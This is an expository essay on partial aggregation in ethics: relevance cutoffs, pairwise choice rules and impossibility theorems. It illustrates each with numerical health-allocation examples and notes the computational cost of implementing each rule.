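If this is right, equal consideration might require only that equal claims get equal weight when they face the same opposition. Anchor by Competition meets this requirement but violates the stronger one that equal claims get equal weight whatever opposition they face.

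This is a coherent answer to the charge that the rule is arbitrary, but it does less to make the billion-person case acceptable. If only the two groups with mild impairments were involved, the allocator would easily favor the billion over the nine. The billion's claims are excluded because of a dying person whom the allocator was already prepared to let die.

### The lifeboat

Anchor by Strength avoids the two-stage problem because every claim in the batch has the same anchor. The last two rows of the table show Tomlin's objection to it. A lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people with mild impairments instead of ten with severe ones. The crew then learns that someone in the first group is dying and could also be saved. But this person's claim raises the cutoff from 1.1 to 10, which eliminates the 100 mild claims. The first group's total falls from 120 to 100, below the other group's 110, so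 the crew's ethics adviser tells them to turn the boat around.

This violates Tomlin's Principle of Addition, the principle that merely adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth choosing over a fixed alternative. A system that recalculates its plan as patients register could cancel a group's treatment because one member turned out to be dying.

Anchor by Strength also has the problem of equal additions. Suppose a dying person joins each side of the original lifeboat choice. The totals change from 120 and 110 to 100 and 210, so the choice reverses. Anchor by Competition gives the same result, because the mild impairments now compete with a death.

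Tomlin also considers two more complicated anchors. The first adds a rule to Anchor by Competition: if any mild claim is irrelevant, they all are. Suppose *A* has ten severe impairments and one mild, and *B* has 101 mild. *B* wins by 121.2 to 111.2. If a dying person joins *B*, the mild claim in *A* becomes irrelevant and, under the added rule, so do the 101 in *B*. *A* now wins by 110 to 100, although the only change was the addition of a dying person to *B*.

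The second repair instead makes a claim relevant if it is at least as strong as another relevant claim. Suppose *A* is one death and *B* is 85 mild impairments. *A* wins, as it should. But if someone with a mild impairment joins *A*, their claim competes only with other mild ones, so it is relevant, which makes the 85 claims in *B* relevant too. *B* now wins by 102 to 101.2, so the dying person loses to people with mild impairments because another such person joined *A*.

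Tomlin suspects, but doesn't claim to prove, that no anchor can avoid both kinds of failure. If claims have different anchors, equal claims can get unequal weight. If they all have the same anchor, adding a strong claim to a group can make the group's other claims irrelevant. The hybrid views discussed below are attempts to avoid both failures.

### Budgets

Most real allocators can divide their money between strong and weak claims. Tomlin thinks people who apply relevance to health systems have in mind a version of Anchor by Strength, in which the system drops every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest in the batch. A proposed Dutch system works roughly this way.

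A example with hypothetical prices illustrates Tomlin's objection. Suppose a hospital trust has $1 million. One dying patient needs a $1,000 treatment, three people have severe impairments that cost $333,000 each to treat, and 999,000 people have mild impairments that cost $1 each to treat. The dying patient's claim sets the cutoff at 10, so the mild claims don't count, and the trust treats the dying patient and the three people with severe impairments. If nobody were dying, the trust would treat the 999,000 people with mild impairments instead of the three with severe ones.

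But the trust can save the dying patient either way, so ignoring the mild impairments does nothing for this patient and leaves 999,000 people untreated. Here Anchor by Strength violates separability even in the strict sense, because the presence of someone whom both plans would treat changes which plan it selects.

Tomlin's alternative allocates the money in steps. At each step, the system chooses between funding the strongest remaining claim and spending the same amount on weaker claims that are relevant to it. In the example, the trust would save the dying patient first. It would then compare severe impairments with mild ones and treat the 999,000.

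In another of Tomlin's cases, this procedure does worse. The trust again has $1 million. One patient needs a $500,000 operation to survive, 40 people have severe impairments that cost $25,000 each to treat, and 10,000 have mild impairments that cost $100 each. In the first comparison, 20 severe impairments (220) outweigh the death (100), so the system sets the dying patient's claim aside and turns to the remaining $500,000. For each $25,000, it can treat one severe impairment (11) or 250 mild ones (300), so it treats 5,000 people with mild impairments.

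That second $500,000 would have paid for the operation. Tomlin asks whether the system owes the dying patient respect only in the first contest or in every contest. If it owes respect in every contest, the procedure fails because it spends money that could save a life on claims irrelevant to that life. Anchor by Strength would instead treat all 40 severe impairments, for a total of 440, and avoid this problem.

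Anchor by Strength still gives no weight to mild impairments when there is a death in the batch. Daniel Hausman objects that every public health system treats minor ailments, and that the public doesn't seem to mind. Voorhoeve replies that citizens may be willing to pay more for a service that covers these ailments, in which case the extra money would not otherwise have been available for the dying. This reply wouldn't apply to an allocator with a fixed budget. For that situation, Voorhoeve points to Oregon's 1990 priority-setting exercise for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Officials recommended ranking tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged.

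### Hybrid views

Another approach matches claims in order of strength instead of deciding at the start which ones count. Aart van Gils and Tomlin call their version Sequential Claims-Matching. As Hart explains, the strongest claim is the first anchor. Once enough relevant claims on the other side match it, the strongest unmatched claim becomes the new anchor. Mild impairments can therefore count after severe impairments have matched a death.

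Horton found a problem with this, which Steuwer restates using an exchange rate of ten weaker claims to one stronger claim. In the terms used here, *A* is one death and *B* is 1,000 mild impairments, so *A* should win. Adding eleven severe impairments to each side reverses this result. Ten of those in *B* match the death, and the eleventh matches one of those in *A*. The 1,000 mild impairments outweigh the ten severe impairments left in *A*, so *B* wins. Mild impairments have then decided the case against a dying person, even though both sides received the same additions.

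Steuwer's own view, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, keeps the matching but gives people with strong claims a veto. Someone can exclude all claims of a type irrelevant to their own if counting those claims would leave their own claim unmet. Steuwer derives this veto from the principle that it is disrespectful to fail to save someone for the sake of people whose claims are irrelevant to theirs.

In Horton's case, the dying person vetoes the mild impairments, and *A* wins. In the lifeboat case, the dying person has no reason to use the veto, because the mild impairments are on the dying person's side and help outweigh the severe ones. Steuwer calls such claims the dying person's allies. Steuwer argues that the view satisfies both Equal Consideration for Equal Claims and the Principle of Addition, because every veto covers all claims of a type, on both sides.

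However, adding the same harm to both sides can still reverse the choice. Suppose *A* has one death and eleven mild impairments, and *B* has eleven severe impairments. Ten severe impairments offset the death, and ten mild impairments offset the eleventh severe one, so *A* wins by one mild impairment. If a dying person is added to each side, the one in *B* can veto the mild impairments, and *B* wins. Steuwer accepts this result on the grounds that the allocator would now owe a justification to a dying person in *B*.

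Steuwer also shows that every partially aggregative view can reach a different result when it weighs claims together than when it weighs them in separate decisions. Suppose *A* has one death and 210 mild impairments, and *B* has eleven severe impairments and 1,000 mild ones. If the system weighs the death against the 1,000 mild impairments, and then the 210 mild impairments against the severe ones, *A* wins both times. If it weighs the death against the severe impairments, and then the 210 mild impairments against the 1,000, *B* wins both times. Whichever the system would choose if it weighed all the claims together, one of these divisions gives the opposite answer. A designer therefore has to justify which claims the system weighs together, as well as the formula.

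The veto also makes Steuwer's view harder to program. Whether a claim counts depends on who would win if it were counted, so the system has to work out the result both with and without each type of claim. Steuwer's worked examples use three types of harm with fixed exchange rates. If the strengths of claims vary continuously, a designer would first have to decide where one type ends and the next begins.

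Hart's hybrid view concerns ties such as Kamm's case of Albert and Betty. Hart agrees with Kamm that Collin's sore throat shouldn't break the tie. But if a hundred people would lose a hand unless the allocator saves Betty, Hart thinks it should save her, even if no number of lost hands could outweigh a life. A single cutoff can't give both results. If lost hands fall below it, they don't count in the tie, and if they are above it, enough of them outweigh a life.

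Hart therefore distinguishes two types of relevance. A claim can be too weak to count against someone's life but strong enough to count against their equal chance of rescue. The formula would then need a second, lower cutoff that applies only when the stronger claims are evenly matched. With a second cutoff of 0.01, a mild impairment could break a tie between two deaths but a headache could not.

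### The jump at the cutoff

Under all these rules, a small change in the strength of claims near the cutoff can greatly change their total weight, even when everyone on each side has the same claim. Against a death, the cutoff is at a strength of 10. Claims of strength 9.99 count for nothing, however many there are, but ten claims of strength 10.01 outweigh the death. A million claims of strength 10.01 count for 10,010,000, as much as 100,100 deaths. In a plain sum, raising a million claims from 9.99 to 10.01 would add only 20,000.

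The total also jumps when the anchor changes. Suppose a million people have claims of exactly 10. If the strongest competing claim is 99.9, the cutoff is 9.99, and the million claims add ten million to the total. If that person's condition worsens slightly and the claim rises to 100.1, the cutoff becomes 10.01, and the million claims add nothing. When *N* claims cross the cutoff together, the total changes by *N* · *c* · *t*, where *t* is the strength of the anchor. The jump grows with the number of people, and a tiny error in measuring one strong claim can cause it.

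Voorhoeve could reply that the cutoff marks a real moral difference, because people whose weaker claims fall below it would have to agree that the stronger claim comes first, while those above it may disagree. But this difference is slight near the cutoff, where a person just above it may barely prefer their own claim and a person just below it may not quite do so. That is a weak justification for a change of ten million in the objective. Alec Walen, whose proposal Mann describes, avoids the jump by letting a claim's weight fall gradually to zero as its strength drops towards the cutoff.

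## Choice rules built from pairwise comparison of claims

The cutoff rules described so far settle choices between two groups. A health service usually has to choose among many plans, and it can't always combine the pairwise verdicts into one decision. It needs a choice function, the kind of rule introduced earlier that picks from all the options without scoring each one separately.

### A cycle among three groups

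Suppose a rescuer can help only one of three groups. Option *D* saves one dying person (total strength 100), *S* cures ten severe impairments (110), and *M* cures a hundred mild impairments (120). With a relevance cutoff of 0.1, *S* beats *D* by 110 to 100, and *M* beats *S* by 120 to 110. But *D* beats *M* by 100 to 0, because mild impairments don't count against a death.

Each of the three options loses to one of the others, so a system designed to choose an unbeaten option would return nothing. A program that compares them in order, keeping the winner each time, would always return the last option, because whichever option wins the first comparison loses to the remaining one.

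*Contractualism and Aggregation* (Norcross, 2002) is the source of the removal case mentioned earlier. In Liao and Lim's version, a rescuer can save one life, a thousand people from severe impairment, or a million people from mild impairment. On some versions of partial aggregation, the life at stake makes the mild impairments irrelevant, so the rescuer sets out to help the thousand. On the way, the dying person dies, or a boulder blocks the route to that person. The mild impairments now compete only with severe ones, so they count, and they outweigh the severe ones by 1.2 million to 11,000. The rescuer has to turn around because an option they had already rejected is no longer available.

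This violates contraction consistency, but in the three-group cycle, any rule that keeps the three pairwise verdicts and chooses from the full menu must violate it somewhere. If the rule chooses *D* from all three, *S* wins once *M* is removed. If it chooses *S*, *M* wins once *D* is removed. If it chooses *M*, *D* wins once *S* is removed. The designer can only decide which removal changes the choice.

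### Why a single score can't produce these choices

Suppose a system gave each option a fixed score *F* and chose the option with the highest score. To match the pairwise verdicts, it would need *F*(*S*) > *F*(*D*), *F*(*M*) > *F*(*S*), and *F*(*D*) > *F*(*M*), which is impossible because *F*(*D*) would have to be higher than itself. The removal case rules out a fixed score even without a cycle, because the rescuer's first choice requires *F*(*S*) > *F*(*M*) and the second requires the opposite.

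The same contradiction follows whatever form *F* takes, whether it is a weighted sum, a complicated non-linear formula or a trained neural network. A designer therefore can't express these choices as an objective for a standard optimiser to maximise.

A score that depends on the menu as well as the option avoids the contradiction. In one sense such a score always exists, since we could give 1 to whatever the rule chooses and 0 to everything else, but we would need to know what the rule chooses before we could write down the objective. A menu-dependent score is useful only if a program can work out the weights from the menu without first finding the rule's choice.

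### Measuring relevance across the whole menu

Voorhoeve's own extension of Aggregate Relevant Claims to larger menus has a score of this kind. The rule compares each claim with the strongest claim that any other option would satisfy. In the three-group case, the severe impairments are relevant to the death and the mild ones aren't, so the totals are 100, 110 and 0, and the system chooses *S*. When each option helps a separate group of people, a program only has to find the strongest claim in each group, set the weights and add up the weighted claims. It must repeat this whenever the menu changes.

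Defenders of this rule deny that it is inconsistent in the removal case. They argue that changing which options are available changes the morally significant features of those that remain, so curing the mild impairments when a life could be saved is a different option from curing them when no life is at stake. On this view, the rescuer never reverses a preference between the same two options. Mann, who calls the approach global relevance, finds this answer convincing.

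Mann rejects global relevance for a different reason. Adapted to the example strengths, the case has three options:

- save one person from death (100);
- cure 1,000 severe impairments (11,000);
- cure 999 severe impairments and a million mild ones (10,989 plus 1,200,000).

The last option beats each of the others in a direct comparison. Its severe impairments alone outweigh the death, and its mild impairments count against the second option's severe ones. But global relevance ignores the mild impairments in every comparison because one of the competing claims is a death, so it chooses the second option by 11,000 to 10,989. A million people go untreated so that one more severe impairment can be treated, and the dying person isn't saved under either option.

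Voorhoeve defends the global approach by saying that respect for the person with the most at stake changes how we should evaluate all the alternatives. Mann replies that respect may require only that we give the mild claims no weight against the dying person's claim. This seems right in the example, because once the system has good reason not to save the dying person, ignoring the million does nothing for that person.

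### Mann's binary account

Mann's alternative uses the kind of reason described earlier, which favours an option over one particular rival rather than over the whole menu, so the system compares options two at a time.

The strength of a claim also depends on what the benefit is measured against. In the earlier allocation problem, this baseline was what the person would have with no help. That works if each person either gets a fixed treatment or doesn't, but it can give badly wrong results when treatment comes in degrees. In one of Mann's cases, the first option leaves one person in full health (a well-being of 100) and a million others with headaches (99). The second lets the one person die (0) and leaves the million in full health (100). Under the third, everyone dies.

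If the system measures from the third option, each of the million has a claim of 99 under the first option and 100 under the second. These claims are all relevant, so the second option wins by 100,000,000 to 99,000,100. The system would let someone die to cure headaches because it had classed the cures as life-saving. Measuring each improvement from the next level down doesn't help. If the one person could end up at any of a hundred levels, their claim to life would be split into a hundred claims of strength 1, none stronger than a claim to be free of a headache.

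A direct comparison of the first two options avoids both mistakes. The one person stands to lose 100 and each of the million stands to gain 1, so the headaches are irrelevant and the first option wins. The drawback for a programmer is that the system has to subtract one outcome from the other for each person, for every pair of plans, because it can't store one strength per treatment.

This settles which option wins each comparison, but not what to do about a cycle. Campbell Brown's proposal, as Mann describes it, treats all the options in a cycle as permissible. In the three-group case, the system could then choose to cure the mild impairments while someone died. In a three-option cycle, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no rule that uses only the results of these comparisons and treats all options alike can distinguish between them.

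Mann's rule, Maximin Partial Justification, also looks at how badly each option loses:

1. Compare every pair of options. If some option loses to none, choose it.
2. Otherwise, keep the smallest group of options that no option outside the group beats. If several such groups exist, keep them all.
3. For each remaining option, take every remaining rival that beats it, and add up the option's claims that are relevant to that rival. This total is the option's partial justification against the rival.
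4. Record the option's lowest partial justification.
5. Choose the option whose lowest figure is highest.

In the three-group case, *D* loses to *S* with 100 in its favour, because the dying person's claim still counts against *S*. *S* loses to *M* with 110 in its favour. *M* loses to *D* with nothing in its favour, since none of its claims is relevant to a death. The rule therefore chooses *S*. Removing *D* still changes the choice to *M*, because *M* beats *S*.

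The table applies the rule to a larger cycle, modelled on another of Mann's cases.

| Option | Total strength | Loses to | Lowest partial justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 100 | Both severe options | 100 |
| Ten severe | 110 | Twenty severe, both mild options | 110 |
| Twenty severe | 220 | Both mild options | 220 |
| 200 mild | 240 | The death, 400 mild | 0 |
| 400 mild | 480 | The death | 0 |

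The rule chooses the twenty severe impairments. It has to use the lowest figure in step 4, because if it used the highest, the system would cure 200 mild impairments when it could have cured 400. The 200 have a partial justification of 240 against the 400, which would be the highest figure in the table, while the 400 have none, since they lose only to the death.

Mann rejects measuring a loss by its margin, because the mild impairments can then have the narrowest loss when the groups are large. Margins seem to work in the small cycle, where *M* loses by 100 while *D* and *S* each lose by only 10. But if *S* has 100 severe impairments (1,100) and *M* has 10,000 mild ones (12,000), *D* loses by 1,000, *S* loses by 10,900, and *M* still loses by 100. The death can never beat irrelevant claims by more than its own strength, while the other margins grow with the size of the groups.

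### Matching claims against one another

Tadros (2019), in *Localized Restricted Aggregation*, starts from the individual claims within each group. On this view, small harms can't count against saving someone from a much larger harm, but they can offset other reasons for saving that person. For example, ten mild impairments on one side could offset a severe impairment on the dying person's side, but never the death itself.

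Tadros calls this local relevance. Under global relevance, also Tadros's term, a claim that is irrelevant to the anchoring claim is not counted anywhere in the decision. Both anchoring rules in the previous section are global in this sense, even when there are only two options. Mann uses "global" for relevance across a whole menu of options.

Local relevance needs a procedure for deciding which claims offset which. *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (Van Gils, 2019) proposes one called Sequential Claims-Matching, which also appears in *Relevance rides again?* (Van Gils and Tomlin, 2020). The procedure matches claims in order of strength, first cancelling equal numbers of the strongest type on the two sides. If one side has some left over, that side wins unless relevant claims on the other side outweigh them. If they do, the procedure cancels the leftover claims against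 relevant claims of equal total weight and starts again with whatever remains.

A programmer would have to fill two gaps in the instructions. The first is which relevant claims to cancel. Suppose, to put numbers on one of van Gils's examples, that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as its rival. Group *A* has one claim of 64, two of 16 and four of 8. Group *B* has three of 32 and twenty of 2. The 64 cancels two of the 32s. If the two 16s cancel the third 32, the four 8s (32 in total) are left against the twenty 2s (40 in total). The 2s are relevant to the 8s, so *B* wins. If the four 8s cancel the third 32 instead, the two 16s are left against the 2s, which are too weak to be relevant to them, so *A* wins.

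Van Gils considers matching the strongest available claims first, matching in whatever way favours the person with the strongest claim, or allowing either choice when the results differ. A separate rule, Strongest Decides, matches claims in the way that favours the person with the strongest claim at every stage. In Horton's case from the previous section, one group faces one death and eleven severe impairments, and the other faces eleven severe impairments and 1,000 mild ones. The dying person would want the severe impairments to cancel each other. Only mild impairments would then remain against the death, so the dying person's group would win, whereas Sequential Claims-Matching favours the other group.

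Hart (2023), in *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation*, argues for balancing similar harms against each other before testing relevance. This gives the same answer in Horton's case without letting one claimant choose the matches. It also prevents the reversals caused by adding identical groups to both sides, since those groups cancel first.

The second gap is how to treat a partly cancelled claim. When a death (100) is weighed against ten severe impairments (11 each, 110 in total), cancelling 100 from each side leaves 10 of the tenth impairment's 11 units. Suppose the dying person's side also has ten claims of 1.05, which are too weak to be relevant to a claim of 11 but strong enough to be relevant to a claim of 10. The dying person's side then wins only if the system judges relevance against the remaining 10. Van Gils favours using the remaining part, but notes that if only a tiny fraction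 is left, very weak claims such as sore throats could decide the outcome.

In the three-group case, matching reproduces all three pairwise verdicts but doesn't select an option when all three are available. Van Gils concedes that every version of the relevance view seems to work only for two groups. Mann also notes that questions remain about Tadros's view in larger choices. Extending the matching to three groups in the obvious way doesn't help, because the result then depends on which claims are matched first. If the severe impairments first offset the death, *M* wins. If the mild impairments first offset the severe ones, *D* wins. If the death first eliminates the mild ones, *S* wins.

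### Letting the affected people vote

Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, proposes a choice rule based on the right to a say. People with a great deal at stake should help make the decision, and a rescuer should do what they decide, even if the rescuer thinks it's a mistake. If the castaways on two islands vote for a lottery, the rescuer should hold one. If the rescuer can't ask them, the rescuer should assume by default that they would vote for their own rescue.

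When everyone has the same stake, each person gets one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Henning supports this with Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which shows that for two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a definite result, treats voters alike, treats options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. Robert Goodin and Christian List later proved a similar result for more options when each person votes for just one.

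When stakes are unequal, Henning weights each vote by the strength of the person's interest and gives no vote to people whose stakes are too small. The theorem doesn't justify these weights, since it assumes the method treats all voters alike. Henning offers the proposal as a sketch and compares it with suggestions for proportional voting in democratic theory.

The test for who gets a vote is recursive. The strongest interest is relevant, and so is any interest close enough to another relevant one. In the three-group case, severe impairment is close enough to death, and mild impairment is close enough to severe impairment, so everyone votes. The totals are 100, 110 and 120, and *M* wins. If *S* is unavailable, nothing links mild impairment to death, so only the dying person votes and *D* wins. Henning accepts both results.

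With a large population, the recursive test can bring back full aggregation. Suppose a decision affects at least one person at each of the strengths 100, 11, 1.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01 (a headache). Each claim is at least a tenth as strong as the one before, so every headache counts and the rule adds up the same strengths as a plain sum. In a batch of ten million claims, gaps wide enough to prevent this would be rare.

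The default assumption about votes also fails when a person would be treated under many different plans. Wanting treatment doesn't determine which of those plans a patient would vote for. If their votes split among several similar plans, a quite different plan could win with fewer supporters.

The rules give the following answers for the three-group case.

| Rule | Choice from *D*, *S* and *M* | Removal that changes the choice |
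|---|---|---|
| Voorhoeve's global relevance | *S* | *D* |
| Brown's rule for cycles | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Mann's partial justification | *S* | *D* |
| Van Gils's matching | No answer | None to assess |
| Henning's weighted vote | *M* | *S* |

### Does "ought to choose" have to be transitive?

Defenders of these rules can accept the cycle but deny that it is a fault. Transitivity is very plausible for "better than", because each option then has some degree of goodness, whatever else is available, but whom we ought to save may depend on who else needs saving. Henning argues that each menu has a different electorate, and that nobody expects different groups of voters to produce one consistent ranking. Henning accepts that someone who arranges the choices in the right order could exploit an agent who acts for these changing groups.

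Liao and Lim answer that transitivity and contraction consistency are plausible for choices too, so they count both in favour of their fixed threshold. The rescuer who turns around in the removal case looks odd even to someone who has no view about which outcome is better.

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the cyclic pattern fails. One of the objections, which van Gils quotes, is about why weak claims should be ignored. People with mild impairments are supposed to see that they should withdraw in favour of the dying person. But when all three options are available and the system would choose *S*, withdrawing doesn't save the dying person and helps only the people with severe impairments, who have no such priority over them. So the explanation that works for two groups doesn't show why the mild claims should give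 way here. Van Gils has no satisfactory answer to this objection.

The objection is strongest against global relevance, which ignores the mild impairments in every comparison. Mann's rule lets them count against the severe ones and still chooses *S*, but it needs a separate justification for comparing how badly the options lose.

### What the comparisons cost

A menu of *m* options has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. Each comparison may have to go through the claims of all *n* people, first to find the strongest competing claims and then to add up the relevant ones. With 1,000 plans and ten million people, that means 499,500 pairs and about five trillion claim checks. At a billion checks a second, this would take about 83 minutes, which is acceptable for an annual budget but much too slow for a system that must respond to each new patient.

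The number of plans is usually the bigger problem, since it can reach 2ⁿ for *n* people. With 20 people, there can be about a million plans, which form about 550 billion pairs. With 40 people, there can be about 6 × 10²³ pairs, too many to check each one.

If one plan beats every other, the system can find it without comparing every pair. It compares the first two plans, keeps the winner, compares that with the next plan, and so on, then checks the final winner against the rest. This takes fewer than 2*m* comparisons, or under 2,000 for 1,000 plans. If the final winner fails the check, no plan beats all the others, and a rule such as Mann's may need the full set of comparisons.

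Grouping identical claims reduces the work further. If there are only four types of claim, the system can describe each plan by four numbers, the number of people of each type it treats. For twenty people, five of each type, this gives 6⁴ = 1,296 plans instead of about a million. For a large population, the system could also treat people in blocks. With each type divided into ten blocks, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 plans and about 107 million pairs of plans, each of which takes only a few additions to compare.

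But the groups hide differences that can matter. Rounding a claim of 9.96 up to 10 makes it relevant to a death, and moves everyone in the group across the cutoff together. People with equally strong claims but different treatment costs also need separate groups, which increases the number of plans again.

The counts also omit who gets treated. Suppose one plan prevents a death and treats ten mild impairments, and another treats ten severe impairments and ten mild ones. If both plans treat the same ten people with mild impairments, those people have nothing at stake, and the second plan wins by 110 to 100. If the plans treat different people, this is Tomlin's two-stage case, and the first plan wins by 112 to 110 under Anchor by Competition. Each plan has the same four counts in both situations, so a system that stores only the counts can't determine which verdict applies.

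A fast rule or a human planner could also reduce the computation by shortlisting 50 plans, leaving only 1,225 pairs to compare. Unlike a fixed ranking, which still picks the best plan if it is on the shortlist, these rules can pick a different winner when a losing plan is left out. In the three-group case, Mann's rule would choose *S* from the full menu, but *M* would win if the shortlist held only the two plans with the highest plain sums, *M* and *S*.

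A system can safely leave out any plan outside the group that Mann's second step keeps, because those plans have no effect on the final choice. But finding that group takes many of the comparisons that the shortlist was meant to avoid. A precaution that needs fewer comparisons is to include in the shortlist at least one plan that treats the strongest claims in the batch. Otherwise, the system could bring weak claims back into the decision by leaving out the plan that made them irrelevant.

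## Impossibility results and the effect of population size

A shortlist can change what a pairwise rule chooses because the rule has no fixed ranking of the options. Welfare economists instead assume a transitive ranking and ask which moral principles it can satisfy.

Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved the central result on partial aggregation in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). Suppose we deny that tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. If we also accept a plausible condition about population size, we have to give the worst off full priority, even when a tiny gain to them requires large losses for any number of well-off people.

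These results describe an option by its distribution of well-being across people, written *u* = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ), rather than by the claims it satisfies. The notation *u* ≽ *v* means that *u* is at least as good as *v*, and *u* ≻ *v* means that it is better. A social welfare function assigns one number to each distribution, so the ranking it produces is always transitive. Therefore, if no transitive ranking satisfies a set of principles, no social welfare function does either.

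### The axioms

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2023) builds on this result with two new principles of aggregation. The table gives the main conditions in symbols. In each case *u* and *v* have the same number of people, *n*, and *k*∗*u* means *k* copies of *u* put together.

| Axiom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | *u*ᵢ > *v*ᵢ for every *i* | *u* ≻ *v* |
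| Pigou-Dalton transfer | *v* moves an amount *ε* from *j* to *i*, with *v*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ − *ε* ≥ *v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *ε* | *v* ≽ *u* |
| Replication invariance | *k* is any positive whole number | *u* ≽ *v* exactly when *k*∗*u* ≽ *k*∗*v* |
| Minimal non-aggregation | *i* is worst off, with *u*ᵢ + *α* ≤ *v*ᵢ ≤ *θ*ₚ; any number of the best off, all at or above *θ*ᵣ, lose at most *β* each and stay best off | *v* ≽ *u* |
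| Quantitative aggregation | *i* loses at most *δ*, and at least *m* others gain at least *γ* each | *v* ≽ *u* |
| Ratio aggregation | *i* loses at most *δ*, and at least a share *λ* of the population gains at least *γ* each | *v* ≽ *u* |

Weak Pareto requires that making everyone better off count as an improvement. Pigou-Dalton transfer requires the same of moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the first doesn't end up worse off than the second. Replication invariance requires that if one plan is better than another for a town, it is also better for two identical towns considered together.

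Minimal non-aggregation is a weaker version of the headache judgment. It requires that, for some large gain *α* and some smaller loss *β*, a gain of *α* for a badly off person outweighs losses of *β* to any number of well-off people. It is weaker because it applies only when the person who gains is the worst off and those who lose are the best off.

Under the two aggregation principles, a small loss to one person must not block large gains (*γ*) to enough others. "Enough" means a fixed number of people in the first principle and a fixed share of the population in the second. Both are less demanding than the paralysis judgment, because each person who gains has more at stake than the person who loses. In all three principles, the constants must stay the same as the population grows.

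### A sequence that leaves everyone worse off

Sakamoto's Proposition 1 shows that no transitive ranking satisfies weak Pareto, minimal non-aggregation and quantitative aggregation together. It applies even to rankings that leave some pairs of distributions unranked.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose that in both principles a large gain is 10 and a small loss is 1, and that *m* is 1,000. Eleven people are badly off, with a well-being of 20, and 121,000 are well off, with a well-being of 100. The poverty threshold *θ*ₚ is 40 and the affluence threshold *θ*ᵣ is 60.

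In the first stage, one badly off person gains 10 and every well-off person loses 1. Under minimal non-aggregation, the result is at least as good as before. Repeating this step for each of the other ten badly off people brings all the badly off up to 30 and all the well-off down to 89.

In the second stage, one badly off person loses 1 so that 1,000 well-off people can gain 10 each. This is acceptable under quantitative aggregation. The same person goes through this eleven times, falling from 30 to 19, and so does each of the other badly off people. Each of the 121 steps benefits a different group of 1,000, so every well-off person gains 10 exactly once.

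| | 11 badly off people | 121,000 well-off people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 100 |
| After the first stage | 30 | 89 |
| After the second stage | 19 | 99 |

Every step leads to a distribution at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last is at least as good as the first. But everyone is worse off in the last, so by weak Pareto it is worse.

The same construction works for any values of the constants. If there are *l* badly off people and each suffers *h* small losses, both groups lose more than they regain when *lβ* > *γ* (for the well off) and *hδ* > *α* (for the badly off). The population is then *hlm* + *l*. The well off must also start high enough to stay above *θ*ᵣ throughout.

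Sakamoto's formula for minimal non-aggregation requires the person who gains to still be the worst off afterwards, but in the first stage each person who gains overtakes the others. The table above therefore requires only that the person be worst off beforehand. The contradiction remains under the stricter wording if we start with one person so badly off that they can receive eleven gains of 10 without passing the threshold. That person then suffers 111 small losses, each of which benefits a different group of 1,000.

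A supporter of partial aggregation would find it hard to reject any single step. In the first stage, the badly off person gains ten times as much as each well-off person loses and is worse off to begin with, so with a relevance cutoff of 0.1 the well-off people's claims don't count. In the second stage, a thousand people have much more at stake than the one who loses, and only an extreme priority for the badly off would block their gains. A pairwise rule can approve every step, but only by accepting a cycle like the one among the three groups in the previous section. A system that made these 132 decisions one at a time would leave all 121,011 people worse off than if it had done nothing.

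### Copying the population

Ratio aggregation avoids this contradiction if the required share is large enough. With a share of 5 percent, the second stage would need 121 separate groups, each containing a twentieth of the population, but at most 20 such groups can exist.

Replication invariance brings the conflict back. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate why with two distributions for five people:

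- *X*: one person has 3 and four have 100.
- *Y*: one person has 0 and four have 200.

Suppose that *Y* is better than *X* under aggregation, because one person loses only 3 while four others gain 100 each. By replication invariance, 100 copies of *Y* are then better than 100 copies of *X*. Starting from the copies of *Y*, we can raise the 100 badly off people one at a time from 0 to 3, taking 1 from each of the 400 well-off people at each step. After 100 steps, the badly off have 3 each and the well off have 100 each, which is 100 copies of *X*. If each step is an improvement under the principle of non-aggregation, so is the whole sequence, and the copies of *X* must also be better than the copies of *Y*, which is a contradiction.

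The copying matters because each badly off person gains only once, while each well-off person loses once for every badly off person in the population. Each well-off person would lose 1 in the original group of five but loses 100 in the group of 500.

Sakamoto's Proposition 2 states that no transitive ranking satisfies ratio aggregation together with weak Pareto, Pigou-Dalton transfer, replication invariance and minimal non-aggregation. Suppose one badly off person loses 1 and everyone else gains 10, which ratio aggregation approves. In 220 copies of this population, there are 220 badly off people. One of them then gains 10 while every well-off person loses 1, and Pigou-Dalton transfers spread the 10 among all 220. After eleven such rounds, each badly off person has regained only 0.5 of the 1 they lost, and each well-off person has lost 11 after gaining 10, so everyone is once again worse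 off.

For some values of the constants, Proposition 3 gives a contradiction without assuming Pigou-Dalton transfer. It applies if, for some number *h*, the population can contain *h* separate groups of the required share and *h* small losses add up to more than one large gain. With a share of 5 percent, gains of 10 and losses of 1, it applies with *h* = 11, because eleven groups make up 55 percent of the population and eleven losses add up to 11.

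Proposition 4 drops the poverty and affluence thresholds. Strong non-aggregation says that for every gain *α*, there is some smaller loss *β* such that the gain to one person outweighs losses of *β* to any number of people who remain better off than that person. Sakamoto combines this with replication invariance, anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being) and strong Pareto (making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement). For populations of the same size, the only ranking that satisfies all four is leximin, which compares the worst-off positions first, then the second worst if those tie, and so on.

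The proof again copies the population. Suppose that a gain of 1 outweighs any number of losses of 0.001. With 50,000 copies there are 50,000 worst-off people, and helping each of them takes 0.001 from every better-off person. The worst off each gain 1 and the better off each lose 50. Replication invariance requires the same verdict for the original population, so a gain of 1 for one person outweighs a loss of 50 for each of the others. More copies would justify a larger loss, so a principle meant to protect people from being outweighed by trivial gains to others ends up giving absolute priority to whoever is worst off.

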